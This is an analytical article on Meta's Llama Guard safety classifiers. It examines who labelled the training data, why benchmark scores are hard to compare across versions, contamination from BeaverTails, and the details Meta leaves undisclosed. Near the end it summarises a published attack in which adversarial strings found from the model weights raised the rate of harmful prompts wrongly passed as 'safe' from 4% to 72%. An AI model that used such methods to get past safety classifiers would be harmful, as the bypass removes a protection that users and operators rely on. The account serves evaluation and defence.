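Recent work on other datasets offers only limited evidence about the labels on these replies. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a dataset of conversations with AI companions, a trained annotator's labels agreed only moderately with those of a group of models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotator then revised the labels after seeing the models' answers, so the final labels were no longer an independent check. *PL-Guard* (2025), which covers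 Polish, has a similar weakness because its annotators reviewed labels that Llama Guard had already suggested. Other projects use voting. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), two Mistral models and Google's Gemma 2 labelled each response by majority vote, which was especially useful for identifying refusals. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes relabelling examples as "Borderline" when the vote split two to one. Voting can expose a mistake that one model makes alone, but not one that all three make. None of these projects tested whether related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones.

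The worry about Llama Guard is therefore plausible but untested. Meta could test it fairly cheaply by asking specialists to label a random sample of the responses that Llama 3 labelled, without showing them its labels, and checking whether the disagreements cluster in particular subjects.

### Llama Guard 4 and the word "Human"

In the Llama Guard 4 card that project-free-llama reposted, Meta doesn't say who or what labelled the training data. Experts wrote some of the new multilingual data and may well have labelled it too, but Meta mentions only the writing.

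NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* page nevertheless gives the labelling method as "Human". This fits poorly with Llama Guard 4's training data, which includes the data from Llama Guard 3-8B and Llama Guard 3 Vision. Llama 3 labelled some of the 3-8B data, and Llama 3.1 405B labelled some of the Vision data. "Human" would be right only if Meta had removed those examples or had people relabel them, and Meta mentions neither.

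NVIDIA's format allowed more than one answer about who or what labelled the data. The *Model Overview* for one of NVIDIA's own guard models, Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B, attributes the overall safety labels to people and the response labels to the three models used for Aegis2.0. None of the three is a Llama model, although NVIDIA built the guard from one. For a newer guard, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025) gives the labelling method as "Hybrid: Automated, Human, Synthetic". But NVIDIA had first-hand knowledge only of how it had labelled its own data, not of how Meta had labelled its data.

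NVIDIA's entry may come from a misreading of Meta's card. On the day of the release, Hugging Face (2025) described the training data as including "human-annotated multilingual data", and NVIDIA uses the same phrase. "Annotated" normally means labelled, but Meta had said that annotators wrote the data. Hugging Face's summary isn't reliable on this point anyway, since it says that the multilingual data had already been used to train Llama Guard 3, while Meta lists it as new. NVIDIA gives the labelling method for the test data as "Undisclosed", which would have been safer for the training data too. Llama Guard 4 was most likely trained on both human and model labels, in unknown proportions.

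## What the test scores can and cannot show about the data

Meta reported better overall scores with each main release, but these scores do not establish that the new training data caused the improvement. Testing that would require running the old and new models on the same examples, with the models differing only in their training data. In all of Meta's comparisons between releases, the models differed in other ways too, and some comparisons barely met the requirement of using the same examples.

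### Each model does best on its own test

Meta compares each new text model with its predecessor on an internal test set, and it uses a new test set for each release. The table combines results from the Llama Guard 2 card, reposted as *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, with the results for English responses in Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B card.

| Model | F1, version 2's test | FPR, version 2's test | F1, version 3's test | FPR, version 3's test |
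|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.665 | 2.7% | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 | 4.0% | 0.877 | 8.1% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | – | – | 0.939 | 4.0% |
| GPT-4 | 0.796 | 15.1% | 0.805 | 15.2% |

The Llama Team attributes Llama Guard 1's low F1 score to the move from six categories to eleven. The model's low false positive rate supports this, because it rarely flagged safe examples and so must have lost F1 by missing unsafe ones. If half the test examples were unsafe, it caught about 51% of them. Much of version 2's lead therefore reflects a change in what Meta counted as unsafe.

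Llama Guard 2's score then fell in the same way, from 0.915 on its own test to 0.877 on Llama Guard 3's. GPT-4's score hardly changed, so the new test doesn't seem to have been harder in general. It probably included defamation and false claims about elections, which Llama Guard 2 had not been trained to flag. But the missing categories can't explain why Llama Guard 2's false positive rate doubled, since a model with fewer categories should flag less. Another likely reason for the lower score is that Meta collected and labelled each test set in much the same way as the training data of the same period, which gives each model an advantage on its own test.

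Meta also ran versions 2 and 3 on XSTest, a public test of whether models reject harmless requests that sound dangerous. The two versions had the same F1 score, but version 3 had fewer false positives. On the internal English test, version 3's F1 score was 0.062 higher.

### Version 3's scores in 2024 and 2025

The Hugging Face copy of the Llama Guard 4 card lists the new model's scores and the change from version 3. Subtracting the change gives version 3's scores on the new test, to within about a percentage point. The comparison uses Llama Guard 3-8B for text and Llama Guard 3 Vision for images.

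| Test | Llama Guard 4, F1 | Change from version 3 | Version 3, implied F1 | Version 3, F1 published in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61% | +8 | 53% | 93.9% |
| Multilingual | 51% | 0 | 51% | 86.2% |
| Single image | 38% | +8 | 30% | 93.8% |
| Several images | 52% | +17 | 35% | – |

In the 2024 English test, Llama Guard 3-8B caught 93.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones. On the 2025 test, its implied rates are 65% and 14%. For Llama Guard 3 Vision, recall fell from 91.6% to 31%. All these figures are for response classification, so a change of task can't explain the differences.

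One difference is that Meta gave each of the thirteen MLCommons categories equal weight in the 2025 English and image scores, which lowers the average if a model does badly in categories with few examples. But Chi and colleagues published Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 for each category in the 2024 test. Those thirteen scores average 0.876 and the lowest is 0.698, so no weighting could bring their average below 0.698. The multilingual score also fell sharply, although Meta averaged it over seven languages instead of over categories.

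The mix of safe and unsafe examples may explain some of the rest. If a test has k safe examples for every unsafe one,

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + k × FPR)

The 2024 English scores imply that the test set had about 1.3 safe examples for every unsafe one. Applying the formula to the 2025 averages gives a ratio of roughly five to nine, but this is only an approximation because Meta had already averaged the scores over categories or languages. With six safe examples for every unsafe one, Llama Guard 3-8B's 2024 recall and false positive rate would still have produced an F1 of about 86%, so the mix explains only a small part of the fall to 53%.

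The 2025 examples must have been harder for version 3, or Meta must have labelled them differently. Meta describes the test only as in-house and doesn't give its size or the source of its conversations and labels. Meta also doesn't say whether it selected examples that earlier models had got wrong. Doing so would have lowered version 3's score, and version 4 could then have scored higher just by making different mistakes.

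The gains don't match version 4's new multilingual and multi-image data either. Multilingual F1 didn't change, while multilingual recall fell by two points and the false positive rate by one. English and single-image F1 each rose by eight points, although Meta lists no new data specifically for those categories. The multilingual data may still have helped by making up for a weakness in the new base model, and the multi-image examples may have helped the model classify single images. The scores can't confirm either explanation.

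The 17-point gain on prompts with several images comes from an uneven comparison. Llama Guard 3 Vision accepts only one image, so Meta gave it the last one in each prompt. If the first picture showed bomb parts and the last showed a kitchen table, the older model received only the picture of the table. It still did slightly better on this test than on single images, which suggests that the text or the last picture often revealed the harm. Meta could have made the comparison fairer by combining the pictures into one image for the older model.

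### The overlap with BeaverTails

Public test sets avoid the problem of a developer designing the test for its own model, but some of the test examples may have been in the model's training data. The Llama Team found such an overlap between Llama Guard 2's training set and the test portion of BeaverTails-30k, a public set of chatbot answers with safety labels.

Llama Guard's training set and BeaverTails both start from prompts in hh-rlhf. The Llama Team kept Anthropic's split between training and test prompts, but BeaverTails may use a different one. If so, a prompt could be in both Llama Guard's training set and the BeaverTails test set, and the model might do better on that test because it had learned from a similar example.

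The Llama Team re-split BeaverTails-30k to match Anthropic's division between training and test data, so that examples built on Anthropic's training prompts stayed out of the test set. On this new test set, Llama Guard 2 scored an F1 of 0.736, compared with 0.599 for Llama Guard 1. Outside researchers who use the standard BeaverTails test don't exclude those examples, so their scores for Llama Guard models may be slightly too high.

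The Llama Team also trained Llama Guard 2 further on the BeaverTails training data. This comes closer than anything else in Meta's model cards to testing the effect of data alone, because the starting model stayed the same.

| Model | F1 on BeaverTails-30k | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.736 | 5.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 with BeaverTails training | 0.852 | 10.1% |

More data changed the model but didn't necessarily make it better at recognising harm. BeaverTails has a lower threshold for "unsafe" than Meta's policy does, so the extra training taught the model to flag more, and both F1 and the false positive rate rose. The Llama Team doesn't report how the retrained model did on Meta's own test, where flagging more might have lowered its score.

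### Data and base model changed together

Between versions 1 and 2, Meta replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3 8B, relabelled the conversations, added five categories and introduced the rewritten policies. Any of these could have improved the scores.

The improvement from Llama Guard 2 to Llama Guard 3 is the one most likely to have come from the data, because the models they were built on, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, are similar. But Meta added multilingual conversations, tool-use examples and harmless prompts together, so it is impossible to tell which addition helped.

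The base model changed most between versions 3 and 4, when Meta cut Llama 4 Scout down to one block in each mixture-of-experts layer. That block was trained to work alongside the others, so removing them may have damaged the model's general abilities. The fine-tuning data may have had to repair some of that damage as well as teach the safety rules.

Meta could isolate the effect of the data by fine-tuning one base model twice, once on the old data and once on the new, and testing both versions on the same examples. It hasn't published such an experiment for any release. Outsiders can't run it because Meta hasn't released the data.

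Even in a controlled experiment, an F1 score alone would not show how a change in the data affected the model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes preliminary experiments in which Alibaba's Qwen team doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, and the model began to classify some borderline cases as safe. A change in the data can therefore raise or lower F1 just by making a model stricter or more lenient, depending on how the test labels borderline cases.

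### Text tests by other teams

Outside researchers have run Llama Guard 3 and 4 on the same public tests. This avoids the problem of Meta's changing test sets, but the base models still differ, so a difference in scores may not come from the training data.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested all four generations in *TRACE*. They work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, and their paper doesn't introduce a competing guard model. They used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, taking the unsafe ones from S-Eval, a safety test set, and the safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four models wrote reasoning and final answers, including two that had been edited to remove their tendency to refuse. Three other models voted on the labels, and people stepped in when no model on the winning side could quote valid evidence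 from the text. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.5 | 63.7 | 63.4 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 73.1 | 63.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5 | 50.7 | 62.9 |

The large improvement came with version 2, and version 4 did worse than version 3 on all three kinds of text. Part of the decline comes from Chinese, which neither version officially supports. In English alone, version 4 trailed by 4 points on prompts and less than 1 point on final answers, but still by 12 points on reasoning, which Meta's documents don't mention in either model's training data.

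Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3-8B had similar F1 scores, but most of version 2's errors were safe text flagged as unsafe, while most of version 3's were unsafe text it missed. Version 3 also had fewer false positives on XSTest and in Meta's English test. The harmless prompts that Meta added to version 3's training data would be expected to have this effect, but the new base model or other new examples could also have contributed.

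The Qwen team, which publishes a competing guard model, also found version 4 weaker than Llama Guard 3-8B. Across seven public tests of English prompts, average F1 fell from 79.4% for version 3 to 75.9% for version 4, which did worse on every test. Across seven tests of English responses, the average fell from 70.7% to 67.5%. About half of this drop came from one test of reasoning text, where version 3 scored 72.0% and version 4 scored 59.3%.

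Alibaba benefits if its own model beats both Llama Guards, but it has no obvious reason to favour the older one. Wang and colleagues, who also publish a competing guard, ran Llama Guard 4 on four of the same English tests and got results within 1.5 points of Alibaba's on each. A faulty setup at Alibaba therefore seems unlikely to have caused Llama Guard 4's low scores on those tests.

The size of the decline is harder to interpret because the public tests define "unsafe" differently. Alibaba's guard, for example, has a middle label, "controversial". Its 4-billion-parameter version scores 69.5% on the prompt test ToxicChat if controversial cases count as unsafe and 82.8% if they count as safe. On another test, Aegis, counting them as safe lowers the score from 90.8% to 76.3%. A change in strictness alone can thus shift a score by far more than the three or four points between Llama Guard 3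 and 4. Similarly, Meta says it left competitors out of the Llama Guard 4 card because they follow different policies.

### Languages other than English

Version 4's multilingual abilities look weaker in outside tests than in Meta's. On a public set of responses called PolyGuard, the Qwen team measured an average F1 of 65.8% for Llama Guard 3-8B and 53.4% for Llama Guard 4. The score fell by about 12 points in Spanish and French and 13 in Italian, all of which Meta supports, but by only about 3 in English. On RTP-LX, a set of multilingual prompts, the average fell from 46.6% to 41.7%.

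*YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another competing guard, reports a multilingual average of 75.2% for version 3 and 63.3% for version 4. Version 4 scored lower in every language listed.

These results don't show that the expert-written and translated conversations were bad data. On PolyGuard and in the *YuFeng-XGuard* results, English scores declined less than scores in the other languages. Pruning the base model may have damaged its knowledge of those languages more than the new conversations could repair. Or version 4 may have become less likely to flag anything in those languages, as the lower recall and false positive rate in Meta's test suggest. Neither explanation fits RTP-LX, where the English score fell by about 12 points, more than twice the average decline. Still, the results make it hard to argue that adding multilingual data produced a better multilingual guard.

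### Rules from outside Meta's taxonomy

Testing a guard model on other organisations' rules can show whether it learned something broader than its own categories. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this, *POLY-GUARD*, from more than 150 policy documents in areas such as finance, law and social media. It is unrelated to the PolyGuard responses above. The researchers used AI models to write examples that broke particular rules and safe examples on the same topics. Most of the researchers work at universities, but two are also listed under Virtue AI, a company that sells its own guardrails.

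Using rules from Instagram, which Meta owns, Kang and colleagues found that average F1 rose from 0.294 for Llama Guard 1 to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. The score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech, which the first version already covered, peaked at 0.777 in version 3 and fell to 0.734 in version 4. They conclude that later models cover more kinds of risk but don't always get better at the common ones.

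Llama Guard 4 also beat Llama Guard 3-8B in ten of the study's twelve areas. In code generation, for example, F1 rose from 13.8% to 39.0%. The exceptions were the two sets of examples based on European law, where version 4 caught less than 4% of the violations.

Some of the scores are less meaningful than they look. On the law examples, Llama Guard 3-8B had a recall of 49.2% and an F1 of 44.2%, which implies that only about 40% of its flags were correct. Half the examples were unsafe, so about 50% of random flags would have been correct. The Specialized Advice category might explain this result. The test might label an explanation of how to file a legal document honestly as safe, while Meta's policy can treat it as forbidden legal advice, so the model would be marked wrong for following the rules it had learned.

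Outside tests can also go wrong in something as basic as the input format. Kang and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3-1B had a higher average F1 than the 8B model (0.485 against 0.423) and took this as evidence that larger guards aren't always better. But the small model's scores imply a precision of 48% to 50% in all twelve areas, about what random guessing would achieve. It also scored close to chance in tests by Wu and colleagues, although Meta reports an English F1 of 0.899. Both teams may have given the model its input in a format that didn't suit it.

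### Images

Outside evidence supports Meta's claim of progress on images. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4 on seven public image tasks, and average F1 rose from 28.7% to 45.1%. The older model scored zero on two of the tasks, apparently because those tasks require judging whether a picture is harmful in itself, which Llama Guard models aren't designed to do. Without those two tasks, the average still rose by 14 points, from 40.1% to 54.2%.

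The gain on images is better established than any gain on text, but the new training data may not be the main reason for it. Wang and colleagues' tasks use one picture at a time, whereas Meta's new image data consisted mostly of examples with two to five pictures. Llama Guard 4 may also have started out better at understanding pictures, because its base model, Llama 4, learned from text and images together during its general training. Meta built the base model of Llama Guard 3 Vision by adding image processing to an existing text model.

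## What Meta's documents do not say

Outsiders can't tell from test scores who or what produced Llama Guard's training data, so they have to rely on Meta's descriptions. Llama Guard 1 is still the best documented release. The table covers what Meta disclosed in each model's own paper or card and, for Llama Guard 3-8B, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. "Partly stated" means Meta described only some of the data or left out an important detail.

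| Disclosure | 1 | 2 | 3-8B | 3-1B | 3 Vision | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated |
| Examples per category | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share of generated text | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Which model generated text | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
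| Source of labels | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
| Checks on generated data | Partly stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Data released | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Inan and colleagues don't give the share of generated text in version 1's training data, but their method implies it, since a Llama model wrote every response and, as far as they report, none of the prompts. They also describe a basic check in which the red team labelled every response and discarded badly formatted examples.

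The column for Llama Guard 4 slightly understates what Meta disclosed. In the card that project-free-llama reposted, Meta gives the ratio of text to image data and says that experts wrote some of the multilingual data. For the older data, Meta refers readers to the Llama Guard 3 cards.

### Cards that refer to older cards

To find out who wrote the English prompts behind Llama Guard 4, a developer who follows Meta's references has to read five documents. In its documentation, Meta refers developers to the model card for technical information. In the card, Meta describes the data as a blend of what it used for Llama Guard 3-8B and 3 Vision, plus some additions. In the 3-8B card, Meta refers to "the English data used by Llama Guard" and cites the 2023 paper, in which it cites Anthropic's paper. The developer learns only from Anthropic's paper that paid crowdworkers wrote the prompts.

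When Meta refers to earlier documents for details of the training data, any ambiguity in them carries over to the later models. For version 2, the Llama Team refers readers to version 1's model card, while the 3-8B card cites version 1's paper, and those two documents give different sizes and sources for the data. In the 3-8B card, Meta also says that a dataset it built before Llama 3 came out contains Llama 3 responses. Meta repeats that sentence in the 3-1B card, and the same confusion affects version 4.

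The Llama Guard 3-8B card also doesn't list Llama Guard 2 as a source of data, and cites it only as a model to compare against. Developers who write their own rules would want to know whether version 3 was trained on the examples in which Llama 2 70B had rewritten the policy to reverse the label, but the card leaves this unclear.

Llama Guard 4's training data may also contain some conversations twice. The Llama Guard 3 Vision dataset already included text from the Llama Guard 3 training set, with dummy images attached, and Meta then blended the vision data with the Llama Guard 3-8B data for Llama Guard 4. Meta doesn't mention removing duplicates.

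### Why nobody can measure the synthetic share

Meta hasn't published the share of model-written material in the training data for any Llama Guard release. Testing whether the data became "increasingly synthetic" would require that share for at least two releases.

Even for Llama Guard 1, the synthetic share of the dataset depends on the definition. It is 100% if an example counts as synthetic when it contains any model-written text, but zero if a model must have written the whole conversation.

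All the responses in Llama Guard 1's training data were synthetic, so the synthetic share could not have risen in later versions. It would have fallen if the experts who worked on version 4 wrote chatbot answers as well as prompts.

The share of prompts written by models rose between versions 1 and 3-8B, because Meta added model-written prompts about search and code interpreters. Meta's description is consistent with either a large or a small rise, as two hypothetical cases show. If Meta added 5,000 model-written prompts to the roughly 10,500 English ones from version 1, models would have written 32% of the prompts. If Meta also added 50,000 multilingual conversations with human-written prompts, the share would be 8%.

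Meta didn't say how much of each kind of new data it added between Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, so even the direction in which the mix shifted is unknown. The share of model-written labels is just as hard to measure.

### What outsiders can't check

Researchers can check whether a model was trained on test examples by comparing them with its training data, but only Meta can do this for Llama Guard, including versions 3 and 4. According to *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, the Llama Team itself found the overlap with BeaverTails.

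Other public tests may have the same problem. NVIDIA's *Aegis2.0* also takes prompts from hh-rlhf. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Llama Guard's results on seven sets of English responses, including Aegis2.0, BeaverTails and a set of reasoning text built from BeaverTails prompts. At least three of the seven could therefore share prompts with Llama Guard's training data. Llama Guard's results were weak, and if there is an overlap, the model might do even worse on new prompts. Meta could settle much of this without publishing any harmful text, by listing which hh-rlhf conversations it used for training.

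Outsiders also can't tell whether Meta had enough examples of rare but serious harms. The last public count for suicide and self-harm is the 89 prompts in version 1. According to the Llama Guard 2 card, the model missed 27.7% of unsafe responses in the Self-harm category, the highest rate of any category, compared with 4.2% for Violent Crimes. A shortage of examples could explain this. But the model missed only 5.7% of Privacy violations and 9.9% of Intellectual Property violations, even though version 1 had no category for either. Meta may have found many new examples for these two categories, or the test examples may have been easy. Category counts would help decide between these explanations.

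Self-harm was also a weak category for version 3 in one of Meta's tests. When Llama Guard 3 filtered the English outputs of the largest Llama 3 model, self-harm violations fell by 31%, while violations in four other categories disappeared. The test may have included very few self-harm violations, though. Filtering inputs reduced them by 62%, and the two percentages match 4 and 8 cases out of 13.

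Other people can do this kind of audit when the data is public. The research institute Ai2 released WildGuardMix, a set of 92,000 labelled examples for training guard models. The Aegis2.0 team analysed its topics and found that child sexual abuse and self-harm were poorly represented. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on another guard model, describes using GPT-4.1 to add a harm category to each unsafe example in WildGuardMix.

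Even when a dataset has been released, papers can describe it differently. *GLiGuard* describes the safety labels in WildGuardMix's training set as human-annotated, but *Aegis2.0* lists that training set as not labelled by people.

### A request without a visible answer

In early 2024 or slightly before, the user RylanSchaeffer opened a discussion called "Release of Training Data?" on the Hugging Face page for *LlamaGuard-7b*, the first model. More than two years later, it had five thumbs-up. The page shows a number next to each discussion that has replies, and this one has no number, so Meta apparently never answered there, though it may have replied privately.

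Later, mishig proposed a link to hh-rlhf. The link gave no access to Meta's responses or labels, and nothing on the page connects it to the request.

Meta received a similar request for the training data of Prompt Guard, its separate detector for attempts to trick a chatbot. In *Can you share the training dataset?*, GoominDev asked whether the data came from open sources and wanted to train other models on it. No answer appears there either.

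### Guard models with better documentation

Aegis2.0 is a useful comparison because NVIDIA started from some of the same material as Meta. NVIDIA combined prompts from hh-rlhf and three other sources with model-written responses and human judgments. Of the dataset's 34,248 samples, 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with responses. Aegis2.0 reports that Gemma 2 wrote 5,200 of the responses (about 30%) as deliberate refusals and that Mistral 7B wrote the rest.

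NVIDIA also describes the labelling in detail. Twelve annotators worked on the data, and they agreed about 74% of the time. NVIDIA says each item received at least three annotations, for a total of 86,736. But that total is enough for only 28,912 items, about 5,300 fewer than the dataset contains. The most likely explanation is that people didn't annotate the 5,200 refusals. Meta's later cards contain too few numbers for a similar check.

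The Aegis2.0 team also ran a kind of experiment that Meta hasn't published for Llama Guard, retraining the same base model several times and removing one more part of the training data each time. Leaving out the refusals lowered the average F1 on four tests only from 0.808 to 0.803. A later step replaced the model jury's labels for responses with the annotators' verdicts on whole conversations, which lowered the average from 0.787 to 0.653.

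The annotators judged each conversation as a whole, so they could mark it "unsafe" because of the prompt even if the chatbot refused. Such a label was not necessarily a mistake, but using it as a response label would teach the model to flag refusals. "Human-labelled" is therefore an incomplete description unless the developer also says what people were judging.

The Qwen team disclosed less about Qwen3Guard than NVIDIA did about Aegis2.0, but more than Meta has about any version since the first. It got unsafe responses from models without safety training, as Meta did for the code interpreter data, but it named one of them, Qwen2.5-72B-Base. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, and the combined labels reached an F1 above 0.9 against a small human-labelled set. The team checked translations with automatic tests and had people review random samples. It admits that errors remain in the labels.

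Meta is not unusual in leaving out the synthetic share of its training data. The Qwen team doesn't give the shares of human and synthetic data either, and it doesn't name the models that wrote the prompts.

Developers can also report category counts without releasing any examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a small guard model for Russian and English, lists the number of unsafe training examples in each of 14 harm categories, 35,013 in total.

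### Possible reasons for keeping the data private

Meta doesn't appear to have given a reason in its Llama Guard papers or model cards. The reasons below are ones a developer in its position might have.

Some of the data could be harmful to publish. It includes answers that Meta obtained by getting models to ignore their safety training, and probably photographs of real people. This concern is weaker for the original English prompts, because Anthropic had already published them along with its own models' answers. A developer can also control who gets the data. NVIDIA, for example, planned to release Aegis2.0 openly but said it would monitor access.

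Licences may be another obstacle. The Aegis2.0 paper warns that GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuardMix's training set, which restricts commercial use, and says a legal department checked the licences of Aegis2.0's own sources. Meta's own models wrote many of the responses in Llama Guard's training data, so those would pose fewer problems. But the Brave search results, the images and the outside annotators' work may all be restricted.

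Publishing the data could also help people evade the classifier, for example by showing which subjects the data rarely covers. But the model's parameters are more useful to determined attackers, and Chi and colleagues point out that anyone can download them. They used the parameters to search for strings of text that make the model answer "safe". In a test on 100 harmful text conversations, adding such a string to the user's prompt raised the share of prompts that the model wrongly passed from 4% to 72%. Keeping the training data private does not stop this attack, though it may hinder people who lack the skill to carry it out.

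Competition is the hardest reason to assess. Meta gives the models away and encourages researchers to develop them further, but a rival with the data could train a similar guard on any base model. However, NVIDIA built a competitive guard without Meta's data. Its Aegis2.0 model averaged 0.808 on the four tests mentioned above, compared with 0.764 for Llama Guard 3-8B.

Concerns about harmful content and licences could justify keeping the examples private, but they don't explain why Meta stopped publishing totals and category counts, which contain no harmful text and are unlikely to breach a licence. The counts might show attackers which categories have few examples, but for version 2 Meta had already published how often the model missed each kind of harm, which is more useful to attackers.
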